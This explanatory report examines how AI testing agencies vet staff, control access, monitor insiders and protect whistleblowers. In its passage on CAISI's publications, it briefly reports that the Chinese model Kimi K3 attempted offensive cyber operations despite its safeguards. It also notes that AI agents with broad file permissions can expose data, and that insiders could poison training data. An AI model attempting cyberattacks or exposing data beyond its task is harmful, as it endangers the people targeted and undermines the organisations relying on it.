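Vetting can also make officials harder to blackmail. An applicant who has told the employer about an affair or a gambling debt has much less to fear from a stranger who threatens to reveal it. But if agencies refused everyone who admitted a problem, applicants would hide their problems and become easier to blackmail. Coercion was a motive for only two of the 67 Americans in Herbig's latest group, but nobody can tell whether vetting is the reason.

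Money is a common motive for spying, but rejecting everyone in debt would exclude many loyal people for each spy it stopped. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of an agency's 10,000 staff have serious debts, and that debt triples the risk of spying from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. On average, the 500 debtors would include 1.5 spies, and 500 replacements without debts would include 0.5. The agency would have to dismiss 500 people to prevent one case of espionage. It would usually do better to learn of the debt early, help the employee arrange repayments, and perhaps move them to less sensitive work for a while. Continuous vetting makes this possible because it can reveal the debt before the employee is desperate.

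### Who is kept out?

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to over a year. Non-citizens cannot get the clearances that much of this work would require. Rules on past drug use disqualify some candidates and discourage others, especially in Silicon Valley.

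Under Executive Order 14409, the government may have a new model for at most 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get it. An agency that discovers on the first day that it needs another specialist cannot clear one before that period ends.

Long and restrictive clearance procedures in Britain can also prevent experts who have not lived there for long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk manager at the AI Security Institute. He gave his own views in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, where he also mentioned pay and rigid promotion structures as difficulties. Even with much faster clearance, the government would still lose many candidates to companies that pay several times as much.

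Speeding up vetting can create new insider risks. The Institute for Law & AI recommends greater use of interim clearances, which give people access before investigators have finished. ClearanceJobs reported that the US government plans to issue more interim Secret clearances through automated rules. An applicant with a clean record and a hidden handler would easily pass such automated checks.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of AI experts who would get security clearances in advance and work elsewhere until the government called them up. The government would then not have to wait for them to be cleared. But some reservists would return to a developer after seeing its rivals' secrets, and they could pass those secrets on. KPMG obtained its first inspection list in a similar way, by hiring someone who had just left the regulator.

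### Should vetting judge contacts or nationality?

An export control order in June 2026 showed how much depends on foreign staff. It required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing two frontier models to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and cut off its own foreign employees' access. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether.

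*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for judging a person's contacts and access instead. American arms export rules already offer a model. In some circumstances, they let a company share technical data with foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing dealings with government agents. Checks would become stricter with greater access. Most employees would need little more than a check against official lists, people who test unreleased models would face a review of their contacts, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny.

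The practical case for this approach is strong. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group that the article cites. A ban based on nationality would also miss most of the moles in the American cases above, who were US citizens. It would clear the engineer from San Francisco, whose parents-in-law live in Shanghai, while a review of contacts would at least raise questions about her. The same review would clear a Chinese citizen who left as a child and has no relatives there.

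The best argument on the other side is that investigators can't check contacts properly where it matters most. They can learn little about a person's life in Beijing without help from the Chinese government, the government they are worried about, so a clean result may only mean that they couldn't see anything. Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can reach relatives who still live in China. On this view, nationality is a crude measure, but the agency can at least verify it.

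This objection justifies caution about a few posts rather than a general ban. An agency that cannot check someone's contacts can withhold the files that would do the most harm if leaked and still employ that person on other work. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* accepts a similar partial restriction. Under American arms export rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so companies would probably have to exclude them from some tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model. This would affect a large AI developer only slightly, but it would affect a government testing body more, because such tests are a large part of its job.

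### Vetting files are a target too

A completed questionnaire is a good guide to how somebody might be recruited, because it records debts, drug use, relatives abroad and, in some cases, psychiatric treatment. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation files it held. The breach exposed data on more than 21 million current, former and prospective federal employees and their family members, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Sessions Opens Hearing on Updates to DoD’s Struggling Background Check System*. The hackers also took millions of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

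NBIS is the government's replacement for the systems that failed, but it also puts every stage of vetting in one place. At a 2024 hearing, Congress heard about dozens of cybersecurity risks in the programme.

Even a staff directory can help a foreign intelligence service. On 28 October 2026 the website Distributed Denial of Secrets published data on more than 41,000 employees and contractors of the Department of Homeland Security (CyberScoop, *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*). The data included names, phone numbers, job titles and email groups, some of which revealed who did undercover or surveillance work. Satter and Vicens confirmed details for a handful of people but could not verify the whole collection (*Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees*, 2026). The hackers said they took the data from a sign-on service run by Okta,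 which said it had no evidence of a breach.

The leaked data would help a foreign intelligence service identify intelligence officials, track them and send them messages that look legitimate, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel*. The data did not come from vetting files, and nothing in the reports suggests that the leak exposed anyone's debts or medical history. CyberScoop also found current CISA staff in the data. Executive Order 14409 required CISA and other agencies to develop the classified tests of AI models, so the data may include people who know about those tests.

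A spy can use a staff directory to choose whom to approach and a vetting file to work out what to offer them. Hackers have claimed to hold data on almost every FBI agent. In *Hacker claims massive FBI data breach* (2026), Reuters found that at least ten entries in a sample, which included home addresses and some relatives' names, appeared to match real people. Reuters could not establish where the data came from, and the FBI was investigating but had not confirmed a breach. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told Reuters that people still occasionally use a leak from 2016 to harass agents.

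An AI agency can reduce this danger by leaving the vetting files with the investigators. The engineer's managers need to know whether she has a clearance, at what level, and whether any conditions apply to it, but they don't need details such as the names of her parents-in-law.

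## How do agencies limit and detect what a vetted insider can do?

Some people who pass vetting will still betray their employer, so agencies also restrict what cleared staff can reach and record what they do with it. These controls work best against someone who takes a lot of data or takes it quickly. They are much less effective against an official who reads a file for a legitimate reason and later leaks it from memory.

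### Who can open which file?

Most organisations start with role-based access. An administrator assigns permissions to a job instead of a person, so every model tester can open the same folders. Properly applied role-based access would have stopped most of the browsing by Manning and Teixeira, whose jobs did not require the documents they leaked.

But an official's role alone doesn't determine what they need to know. Two inspectors with the same role may be examining different companies, and a purely role-based system would let each of them see both companies' files. A better system also checks whether the inspector is currently assigned to that company's case, and removes access when the case ends. Officials also tend to accumulate permissions. When an official moves from testing to policy, the new manager requests the access the new job needs, but often nobody asks to remove the old access.

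Compartments are weakest where files from several of them are stored together, such as in a search index, a nightly backup or the director's inbox. Schulte copied the CIA's hacking tools from the backups. An agency can encrypt each company's files with a separate key and give the keys to an office that doesn't run the servers. Administrators can then move and back up the files but not read them. Lists of readers also grow over time, because approving a colleague avoids an immediate argument and usually causes no visible trouble.

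The pressure to add readers can come from the top. Access software enforces whatever list of readers an agency's leaders approve, so it cannot stop them from approving the wrong people. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the US Office of Personnel Management had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. She found that the government had no credible explanation of why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the agency (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office spent 18 months auditing DOGE's data practices and still could not tell whether agencies had protected the public's data. Two of the agencies that gave it incomplete answers, the SEC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, are regulators (FedScoop, *Agencies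 largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, 2026).

### Two people, no memory sticks

Under the two-person rule, nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. If one administrator requests a copy of a model's weights, for example, a second must approve it. In joint guidance with the NSA and other allied agencies on deploying AI systems, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) suggests applying this rule to model weights and limiting access to privileged users.

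A two-person rule gives less protection when a thief can choose which colleague to ask. If one administrator in 1,000 would steal and the agency paired them at random, both members of a pair would be thieves one time in a million, but the three people who passed inspection lists to KPMG were linked by friendship. Boredom is probably a more common problem than collusion, since someone who approves forty transfers a day soon stops reading them. The second person also has to understand the request well enough to refuse it. Requiring two people roughly doubles the staff time for each action, so a small agency can require this for only a few actions, such as exporting an archive or changing who can see the logs.

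Agencies also limit copying. They disable USB ports, block personal email and online storage, and run software that searches outgoing files for classification markings or certain phrases. These measures stop many honest mistakes and make bulk theft much harder. But prosecutors say that Rogers, the Federal Reserve adviser, removed the markings before emailing documents to himself, which would have got them past a filter that looked only for markings. No filter catches notes on paper (Laatsch), memorised text (Montes) or a phone call (Wada). An agency can make staff leave their phones outside. It can also give each reader a copy with tiny differences in spacing or wording, so that a leaked photograph shows whose copy it was, though a leaker can usually avoid being traced this way by retyping or summarising the document.

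### Logs that administrators cannot alter

Schulte could delete the CIA's log files because he had administrator rights on the server that held them. One defence is to make any change to a log obvious with a hash, a short string computed from the log's data. Even a slight change to the data will almost certainly change the hash.

The system computes a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

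hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An administrator with full control of the machine could recompute the whole chain, so the system has to keep sending the latest hash to a second machine that other people run. It should also send a copy of every entry, because a hash can prove that somebody changed the log but can't restore the original entries.

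Even a perfect log records only which account did something, so it is little help if staff share passwords, as the CIA's developers did. Somebody also has to read the log, and the FBI failed to check its record of Hanssen's searches for his own name.

### When someone moves or leaves

An agency should withdraw all of a person's access, including remote logins and door passes, on the day they no longer need it. Schulte exploited access he still had after a dispute at work, but ordinary resignations are a risk too, and waiting until the last day can be too late. Brian Sweet copied the audit regulator's files shortly before he left for KPMG, while he was still allowed to log in. An AI regulator could let a departing tester finish routine work but cut off access to developers' files as soon as the tester resigns. If its ethics rules require staff to disclose job talks with developers, it could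 cut off that access when the talks begin.

### Executive Order 13587

The United States made many of these controls government policy after Manning's leak. *Executive Order 13587*, which President Obama signed in October 2011, begins by stating that national security requires classified information to be "shared immediately with authorized users around the world". Obama therefore kept the wide sharing that had given Manning access to so many cables, and tried to make it safer.

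Each agency that uses classified networks must name a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. It reports the results every year to a steering committee, which the Office of Management and Budget chairs jointly with the president's national security staff. The committee chose its first priorities in 2012. *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, a later government memo, lists them as removable media, less anonymity (so that the network can tie each action to an identified person), insider threat programmes, access control and auditing.

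In November 2012 Obama issued the minimum standards for the programmes. They require agencies to do the following:

- Bring together information from personnel, security, counterintelligence and computer records, and have a procedure for responding to it.
- Give the programme's staff access to those records, and train them in privacy law as well as investigation.
- Have users of classified networks acknowledge in writing that the agency may monitor them.
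- Train all cleared employees to recognise and report warning signs, within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.

The National Insider Threat Task Force says that programmes must cover classified information in every form, including paper, and the people with physical access to it.

Contractors have similar duties. Under the rules in DCSA (2026), a company cleared for classified work must appoint a senior official for insider threats and collect and report warning signs. Its cleared employees must report anything that could affect a colleague's eligibility for access. A private laboratory that tests models for an AI regulator would have none of these duties unless it held a clearance.

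The order's success is hard to judge. Schulte, Teixeira and Rahman all took the documents they leaked after the standards came out. But nobody knows how many people the programmes have deterred or stopped early, and agencies have an interest in rating their own programmes favourably.

### CISA's 2026 guide

Organisations outside the classified world can follow the voluntary *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, which CISA revised on 9 September 2026 for the first time since 2020. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the new edition advises organisations to form a group of physical security, personnel, IT, legal and privacy staff who can combine what they know. The CIA failed to combine what its staff knew about Ames and Schulte.

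The guide also covers remote work, visitor screening and dismissals. When someone is dismissed, it recommends removing their physical and remote access according to risk, recovering equipment and making sure they do not re-enter the building unescorted. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists what CISA regards as the marks of an effective programme, including knowing which assets matter most, tracking access, and working directly with people who seem to be moving towards harmful behaviour before they act.

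Reports disagree about what CISA's guide covers on AI. Security Today says it warns that privileged insiders could poison training data, alter a model's parameters or put sensitive information into unapproved AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* says the new material covers only AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) agrees, and notes that this leaves out AI agents, which many organisations now give standing permission to open files and act on them. An agent with broad permissions can expose data without anyone intending it to. A testing body that lets agents run its evaluations would have to limit their access as carefully as it limits its staff's.

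CISA also cites research that puts the average yearly cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million per organisation, up from $16.2 million, and the average time to contain one at 81 days. The figures come from businesses and include ordinary negligence, so they are weak evidence about espionage.

### How does software notice something odd?

Monitoring software usually works out what is normal for each employee, such as working hours, files opened and pages printed. It then compares each day's activity with that person's past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs. If a tester who normally opens 20 files a day opens 400 at eleven at night, the software alerts an analyst, who investigates.

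Newer products monitor for subtler signs. INSA, the association of intelligence agencies and contractors, suggests in a paper on AI and insider risk that AI could flag changes of tone in messages, shifts in access patterns and dips in productivity. All three could have an innocent cause, such as a new baby, and INSA also cautions against treating every disengaged employee as a threat.

Spies are so rare that nearly all alerts will concern innocent people, as with the polygraph, and monitoring repeats the test every day. An agency with 300 staff has about 75,000 staff-days a year (300 staff × 250 working days). If the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, analysts will investigate 75 false alarms a year at an agency that probably employs no spy. They can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then they will miss someone who steals slowly. If an employee has taken three pages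 a week since they were hired, their behaviour looks normal because the software has learned it as their baseline.

Mika Aalto, whose company sells security training, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", since everyone the software monitors is authorised to be there. Rex Booth, a security executive at another vendor, added that when someone uses a valid login, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen password. Both men have products to sell, but the NSA's failure to notice Snowden's large transfers supports their claims.

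Alerts are more useful when they flag actions that almost nobody takes innocently. For example, few FBI agents have a good reason to search the case system for their own address. An agency can also plant decoys, such as a file called "Security plans, all developers" that no task requires anyone to open. A curious but loyal employee might still open it, so even after this alert, the agency should talk to the employee before accusing them.

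There is little independent evidence of how often detection software catches real insiders, because organisations rarely share data about their own cases. Many researchers use artificial data from Carnegie Mellon University, in which invented employees carry out scripted thefts. A program can do well on this data by learning to recognise the scripts, so a good result doesn't show that it would catch a real insider.

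### The critical path

Psychologists have tried to describe how an ordinary employee becomes a threat. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes that people who arrive with certain vulnerabilities come under stress and start to behave in worrying ways, and that their employer then ignores the behaviour or makes things worse. In this model, the risk grows as these factors accumulate.

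| Part of the path | Examples | Who in an agency might know |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Past rule-breaking, poor social skills, psychiatric problems, risky contacts | Vetting staff |
| Stress | Divorce, debt, a missed promotion | Managers, friends at work |
| Concerning behaviour | Quarrels, security breaches, unexplained travel | Colleagues, IT and security staff |
| Poor response by the organisation | Ignoring reports, careless investigation, abrupt dismissal | Often nobody |

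Unlike a list of warning signs, the model includes the employer in the explanation. Managers can also act on it, because although they can't change an employee's personality, they can handle a missed promotion decently.

Looking for several factors together should also reduce false alarms. Suppose one employee in five has a predisposition, one in four is under serious stress and one in ten behaves worryingly, and these are unrelated. Only 0.5% of innocent staff would show all three, or about 50 people in an agency of 10,000. If the agency also had ten spies and every one of them showed all three, one in six of the people it flagged would be a spy, which is far better than any polygraph. Both assumptions are generous, because stress causes bad behaviour, so many innocent people will have both, and plenty of spies would not show all three signs.

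The evidence for the model comes mostly from looking back at known offenders. An investigator who already knows that someone was a spy can nearly always find a stressful year and a quarrel in the file. A proper test would score employees before anyone knew who would offend, then wait to see who did. Because there are so few spies, that would take an enormous group and many years. In 2022 Shaw and another psychologist, Mark Lenzenweger, were still setting out the research that the model needed. The model also describes people who change after they join, so it does not fit Montes or Littlejohn, who took their jobs to get at the secrets. Managers can reasonably use it as a checklist for deciding who needs help, but not to calculate how dangerous someone is.

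### Surveillance or support?

Colleagues notice things that software cannot, such as a man putting notes in his pocket, and they know what is usual for him. But Teixeira's colleagues held back partly because they expected security officials to overreact, and an agency that treats each report as the start of a criminal inquiry will soon receive fewer reports. Colleagues may also unfairly report someone they dislike, or become suspicious of a phone call in Chinese that they would ignore in English.

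Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon examined whether treating staff well reduces insider threats. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), they argued that employers rely too heavily on restriction and punishment, which can breed the resentment they are meant to contain. They studied a few past incidents and surveyed a small group of organisations about how absorbed staff were in their work, how connected they felt to colleagues, and how supported they felt by the organisation. Organisations where staff felt better supported reported less insider misbehaviour.

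The researchers called the work exploratory, and the evidence is weak. It covered only a few organisations, which were already interested in insider threats. Causation could also run the other way, because an organisation that has just caught a thief may tighten its rules and lose its employees' goodwill. Most of the misbehaviour in the survey was far less serious than espionage. Better management might have helped with Schulte, but it would have made no difference to Montes, who was a committed Cuban agent with a successful career.

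Evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed on whether monitoring reduces misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Measured theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel and colleagues, 2022) found that people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker when they thought their employer treated them fairly. Restaurant theft is frequent and follows patterns that software can learn, which helps to explain why monitoring worked there.

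For an AI agency, the sensible compromise is probably to monitor access to sensitive files closely and employees' personal lives only lightly. Few people object to logging every time someone opens a developer's security plan, but software that scores the mood of employees' emails would offend many of them, and the agency's best testers could leave for better-paid jobs.

### The CISA director and ChatGPT

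CISA, which wrote the 2026 guide, had recently had trouble with its own acting director. Madhu Gottumukkala began leading the agency in May 2025 and soon asked its chief information officer's staff for permission to use ChatGPT, which CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked for most employees. That summer he uploaded contracting documents to the public version that were unclassified but marked "for official use only". The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT* takes this account from a Politico report, which relied on unnamed DHS officials. One official said he had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the permission.

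CISA confirmed that he had permission, "with DHS controls in place", and called the use short-term and limited. It said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an exception that some other employees also had. But Hindustan Times' *'Forced access, then abused it'* reports that sensors flagged the uploads in August, with several warnings in the first week alone. Either the alerts came weeks after the uploads or one of the accounts is wrong. DHS also had its own chatbot, DHSChat, and nobody has publicly explained why it was not sufficient.

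No public evidence shows that anyone outside OpenAI saw the documents, and contracting papers are much less sensitive than war plans. The same habit would be more serious at an AI regulator, because an official who pasted Anthropic's security plan into ChatGPT for a summary would be giving it to Anthropic's main competitor.

The sensors worked, but their warning came after the upload, when the document could no longer be retrieved. The block that stops ordinary employees from making such an upload would have prevented this one, but CISA had lifted it for its own leader.

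Senior officials are hard to control because the people who run the controls work for them. A junior IT manager who refuses the director's request risks their career. That summer, Gottumukkala reportedly failed a polygraph test that he had pushed to take, although he disputes that description. CISA then put at least six career employees on leave. According to a letter that Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) published, they were under investigation over what they had told him about needing the test to see certain closely restricted programmes. The notice of their leave is dated 4 August, the same week as the ChatGPT alerts. Nothing shows that the two matters were connected, but anyone handling the alerts would have known that staff who got in the director's way could be investigated and put on leave.

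DHS headquarters reviewed Gottumukkala's uploads, so someone above him was able to ask questions, but it has not published the outcome. Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala for the review, the list of documents and the terms of his permission. He also asked whether anyone had requested that OpenAI remove the files. Cybersecurity Dive reported that DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters on 26 February 2026 and that an official praised his work.

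An exception is safer if the person who decides on it does not report to the person requesting it. It should cover named kinds of material and expire on a fixed date. Alerts about the head of an agency should go directly to someone outside it, such as an inspector general. Otherwise, a subordinate sees them first and has to decide whether to report the boss.

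## Can secrecy and vetting coexist with whistleblowing and political independence?

The staff who saw the alerts about CISA's director worked under a parent department that could review those alerts. But an official who thinks an agency's leaders are hiding a dangerous test result may have nobody above them to tell, and the agency's security office would treat a call to a journalist as a leak. Governments can also misuse the controls, citing security when they revoke a clearance or order a polygraph test because they dislike someone's opinions.

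### What does secrecy protect, and what can it hide?

The main argument for secrecy is that developers will share less if they expect leaks. Aviation offers some evidence. When the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes in 1975, many distrusted the agency because it could also punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports the next year and has received a steady flow since. But NASA publishes reports with the names removed, so the scheme is better evidence for keeping pilots anonymous than for keeping their mistakes secret.

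Some secrecy protects the public directly. CAISI's testers would have helped criminals if they had published the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them. A regulator also has to keep its test questions secret.

When a regulator stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether it has a good reason, missed a danger or gave in to a company. In November 2004 David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his findings on heart attacks among people who took the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA disputed his account. The manufacturer had already withdrawn the drug, but his testimony made the argument inside the FDA public.

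In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials, who included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were reportedly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, replied in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He said he shared their concern about adversaries stealing American technology, but he wanted them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its findings.

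The security argument is stronger for some findings than for others. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, but a report that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party propaganda could not. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about such propaganda, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish them where appropriate. The halt was not yet total, since in July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

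### Where could an official report a suppressed danger?

Suppose a tester at the American centre, now called CAISI, finds that an unreleased model gives real help with building a biological weapon, and managers shelve the result to please the developer. The tester is a civil servant, so the Whistleblower Protection Act normally applies. It protects employees who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger category matters most here because shelving the result of a voluntary test may not break any law.

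The tester can take the evidence to the Commerce Department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. The Act also protects reports to Congress, with restrictions on classified material.

US whistleblower law can protect a disclosure to a newspaper if the information is unclassified and no statute specifically forbids its release. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights to save on hotel costs, shortly after it had warned of a hijacking plot. The government dismissed him for breaking its secrecy regulations. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that only a statute, not a regulation, could remove his protection. A government AI tester who told a reporter that managers had shelved a result might have the same defence,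 but probably not for handing over the developer's documents, because the Trade Secrets Act, which restricts such disclosures, is a statute.

An analyst at the NSA has fewer options. Under a separate law for intelligence staff, the analyst can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass the complaint on, the analyst can approach the committees directly, after telling the agency's head and following instructions for doing so securely. The law excludes differences of opinion about policy, and managers could easily describe a dispute over a model's dangers as a policy disagreement. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a leading role in testing models for cyber abilities, so it moves some of the work to people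 with narrower protection.

| Rules | Which officials they cover | Where a protected report can go | Where protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most civil servants, including CAISSI's | Inspector general, Special Counsel, Congress, sometimes the press | Giving the press classified material or, probably, trade secrets |
| US intelligence whistleblower laws | Staff of the NSA, CIA and similar agencies | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | The press; disagreements about policy |
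| EU Whistleblower Directive | Officials of member states | Employer or a designated authority; the public as a last resort | Classified information |
| EU Staff Regulations | The AI Office's own staff | Their institution or the EU's anti-fraud office, then the heads of EU institutions or the Ombudsman | The press |
| California's SB 53 | None | Senior company staff, the state's attorney general, federal authorities | The press; most company employees |

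The EU Whistleblower Directive protects both company employees and national officials, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act within three months (six in some cases), or immediately if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. AI Office staff may lack this right when reporting their own institution, because they have to use the EU's Staff Regulations, which have no such provision.

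SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover the California officials who receive the developers' reports, so they have to rely on the state's general whistleblower laws. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act protects civil servants such as the AI Security Institute's testers, unless the disclosure is itself a crime.

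American whistleblowing channels have become weaker since 2025. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January, citing changing priorities. A federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. Trump also dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel. Agency leaders can also obstruct complaints. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

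### Do working channels reduce leaks?

Supporters of protected channels argue that officials who can report a problem safely have less reason to call a journalist. Two cases fit this argument. MacLean first went to a supervisor and an inspector general's office, without result. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine a wasteful surveillance programme and later talked to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, then settled for a misdemeanour. Snowden cited Drake's treatment as a reason to distrust official channels.

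These men explained their choices after the event, and nobody can observe the leaks that a good channel prevented. The best statistical evidence comes from companies. In a 2020 paper, the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch examined internal hotline records from about a thousand American companies and found that those whose staff used the hotlines more faced fewer lawsuits later and paid less to settle them. That is encouraging, but the study measured lawsuits rather than leaks, and well-managed companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals.

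Many of the insiders in earlier cases would have ignored even a perfect reporting channel. Teixeira wanted to impress his friends and had no wrongdoing to report, and Wada wanted a job. Littlejohn wanted the public to see Trump's tax returns, and an inspector general would not have published them. Reporting channels are most likely to help when an official has found a breach of the rules or a hidden danger. They help less when the official objects to a policy that the agency's overseers have already approved. An AI tester who thinks a lawful release is reckless could be in that position.

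Monitoring can also make a whistleblowing channel useless. Around 2010 the FDA suspected several of its scientists of leaking a manufacturer's confidential information. The scientists had complained to Congress that managers were pushing them to approve unsafe medical devices. The FDA installed software on their computers that captured images of their screens and their emails, including messages to congressional staff. The health department's inspector general later found that the agency had reasonable concerns about a leak but had not properly considered beforehand whether such broad monitoring was appropriate. An AI regulator could easily do the same, because companies would also demand to know who had leaked their information.

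### Clearances and polygraphs in 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials. Nearly all had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that emails from Hunter Biden's laptop might be part of a Russian operation. In the order, Trump accused the signatories of using the standing of the intelligence agencies to influence an election. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led CISA during the 2020 election and had called the election secure. The White House accused Krebs of abusing his position to suppress conservative opinions. It also suspended clearances at his employer, a security company, and he resigned within days.

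In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of politicising or mishandling intelligence, but her published memo gave no evidence about any individual. One of the 37 was Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on AI, and The New York Times reported that the NSA's acting director had tried to protect him. Revoking his clearance deprived the agency of some of the expertise it needed for testing models.

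Presidents have broad authority over classified information, and a former official has no right to keep a clearance. But critics say the revocations punished people for their opinions and for work they had done for opponents, without the individual assessment that vetting is supposed to involve. Courts have long been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions, which makes revocation an attractive way to retaliate. In December 2025, however, Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers, finding that the government had probably acted in retribution. The ruling was preliminary, but it also matters to whistleblowers, because an official with a classified complaint needs a lawyer who can lawfully hear it.

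Agencies also turned to polygraphs. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tested staff to find out who was leaking plans for immigration raids, which it said endangered officers. That worry is legitimate if someone did warn the targets of a raid. The Pentagon announced a leak inquiry in March that could include polygraph tests, and removed three senior aides in April. The aides denied leaking and said nobody had told them what they were accused of disclosing.

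The New York Times reported in July that the FBI had asked some senior staff during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. Polygraphs are inaccurate at finding spies, and this question would not be aimed at finding them, since criticising a director is not a security offence. Asking it would also teach staff to keep quiet about a director, even one who is a security risk.

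### Why did Collin Burns leave CAISI?

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his post as head of CAISI in April 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

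The Commerce Department gave a milder account of the same events. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had actually started the job, but they don't conflict on why he was replaced, because the department gave no reason.

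An AI agency could object to a candidate like Burns on three separate grounds: conflict of interest, disloyalty and political disagreement. A conflict of interest comes from someone's position, such as owning shares in a developer or hoping to return to it, and an honest person can have one. The usual remedies are to sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the old employer. Disloyalty means secretly serving someone else, and an agency needs evidence of conduct before alleging it. Political disagreement is neither of these, though it can motivate disloyalty. Laatsch offered secrets to a foreign government because he objected to Trump's administration, but millions of people share his objections and almost none of them spy.

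Nobody publicly accused Burns of disloyalty. A conflict of interest was a fair concern, because a director who had to stay out of every decision about Anthropic would have missed a large part of a small centre's work. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. This looks more like a quarrel with Anthropic than a rule about conflicts of interest, although the evidence for the White House's motive comes from press reports, not an official explanation.

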